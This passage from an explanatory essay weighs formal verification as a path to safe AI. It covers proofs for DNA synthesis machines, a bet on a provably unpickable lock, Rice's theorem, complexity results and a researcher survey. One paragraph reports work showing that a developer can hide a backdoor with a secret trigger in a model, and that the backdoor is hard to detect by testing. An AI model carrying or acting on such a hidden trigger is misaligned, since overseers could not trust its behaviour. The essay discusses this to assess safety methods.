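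Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, avoids modelling the body by changing what has to be proved. He had earlier helped to propose DNA synthesis machines that come with proofs of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each sequence is safe for humans, and said it would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that the machine would not have to judge safety at all. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine never makes anything else:

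G (made(s) → permitted(s))

This is a level 3 property, about as simple as the rule on payments. Proving it can help against a biological threat without any model of biology. But the guarantee no longer covers harm itself. The board may permit something dangerous by mistake, and someone may own a machine without the guard. Researchers also have to wait for approval of each new sequence. Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes. Establishing this requires inspections and protection against tampering.

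Developers could restrict an assistant in the same way, by letting it answer only with leaflets that doctors have reviewed. They could easily prove that it never shows anything else, and no search through drafts would evade the rule. But the assistant could no longer hold a conversation, and a leaflet may still mislead a reader it was not written for.

Some supporters of formal methods describe their limits much as critics do. The post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025) explains that a proof assures us that software matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. It compares defences to layers of Swiss cheese, with formal proof as only one layer even if it has no holes.

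### A bet about a lock

A more modest test of the programme, involving no people or living cells, is to design a mechanical lock and prove that nobody can pick it. This is one of 14 projects listed in *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024). In an ordinary lock, the same parts sense the shape of the key and check whether it is right, and lockpickers exploit this. Omohundro suggests physically separating the two functions, so that the part an intruder can reach holds no information about the correct key.

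In the discussion below the list, Hatfield-Dodds called the lock a compact test of the overall approach and offered to bet against it. He had declined an invitation to co-author the guaranteed safe AI paper, and one of those who did co-author it accepted the bet. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000 on these terms:

- He wins if the end of 2026 arrives without a formally verified design that rules out mechanical picking and at least three matching locks built to it.
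- If the locks exist, his opponent wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick one by the end of 2027 and all have failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an attempt succeeds.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone produced the locks, both men give half their stake to charity.

The lock design must allow at least 1,000 different keys, and the people trying to pick it may study it in advance. One reader suggested defining "pick" more closely, since someone might build a device that works in a way no lock designer had considered. The bettors instead left disputes to an arbiter. They expected that, even for a lock, a person might have to decide whether the specification captured what was intended.

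The opponent later put his chances of winning below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He did not concede because he was unsure how much AI alone might achieve. At these odds, he breaks even with a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%). If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried to build the lock, the result will be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible.

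### What the theorems rule out

Shortages of effort or skill are practical obstacles, and AI can remove some of these quickly. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, which shares its title with the list of projects, Tegmark (2025) reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in one year. Similar progress also led ARIA to shift money from training models to building tools. Progress cannot overturn a theorem, however, so the exact scope of each theorem matters.

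The best known is Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953:

For any non-trivial property of the function that a program computes, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

"Non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others don't. One such property is "never outputs the forbidden sentence, whatever the input". If a checker could decide this for every program, it could also be used to decide whether any program P ever finishes. We could write a new program that runs P, discards the result and then outputs the forbidden sentence. The new program outputs the sentence exactly when P finishes, so checking it would determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide that for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

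The theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. The developers of seL4 and CompCert wrote programs and proofs together, and a checker only had to confirm the proofs. A checker that is allowed to answer "don't know" about some programs can also be right about every program it approves. A guard that rejects every program without a proof also rejects some safe ones, which reduces usefulness but not safety. Omohundro relies on this when he argues that engineers should design systems to be checked, instead of trying to check arbitrary systems.

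Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to a single pass through a neural network of fixed size. The network always finishes, and a computer can represent only finitely many inputs to it, so in principle a program could try them all, though this would take too long. But no general checker exists for an agent that can keep running and store unlimited notes.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proves that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification", roughly a system checking what its own behaviour means, are NP-complete. This means that no known method is fast in every case. Checking ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet the leading tools solve most of the problems in the annual verification competition. Designers can often avoid the hard cases by keeping the part that needs checking small and simple.

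Young also uses information theory to show that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as harm must be incomplete. This rules out level 7 for such concepts, so no formula will cover every case of harmful advice. An incomplete specification can still be useful. The 110% limit on reactor power doesn't cover the cooling water, but the owners should still enforce it. Young proposes safety bounds that physical mechanisms enforce regardless of the software's state, which don't require a definition of harm.

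Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that an untrustworthy developer can hide a backdoor in a model during training, so that a secret trigger changes the model's behaviour. Detecting the backdoor without knowing the trigger would be as hard as breaking a code. This limits what anyone can learn from testing a finished model, but a guard that checks each action does not have to find the trigger.

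### How researchers rate the work

The Singapore Consensus includes verification and validation in its research priorities, but O'Brien and colleagues note that overviews of this kind do not rank research directions. To produce a ranking, they invited 515 researchers to take a survey, and 53 rated topics within their expertise from a list of 105. Respondents scored each topic they rated from 1 to 5 on importance (whether solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage) and tractability (whether $10 million over two years would bring clear progress).

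| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |

When O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two scores, formal verification came 54th of the 76 topics with enough ratings. With only 11 raters, the exact rank means little, but the gap between the two rows is large. Respondents disagreed most about "building verifiable and robust AI architectures". Its tractability scores had a variance of 2.97, while an even split between ones and fives would give about 4. The average score is therefore a poor guide to what a typical expert thinks.

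The survey closed in March 2025, before much of the recent progress in automated proof, so experts might now rate formal verification as more tractable. Some researchers are already more ambitious. *Position*, a 2025 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, calls formal methods the principled foundation of safe AI and proposes using them to prove that trained models have desired safety properties. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, the abstract of a 2026 keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, describes methods that can certify properties such as the risk of catastrophic responses in conversation, with stronger guarantees than benchmarks or attempts to provoke failures. Someone still has to decide which responses count as catastrophic, which is much easier for instructions on building a weapon than for advice to a mountaineer.
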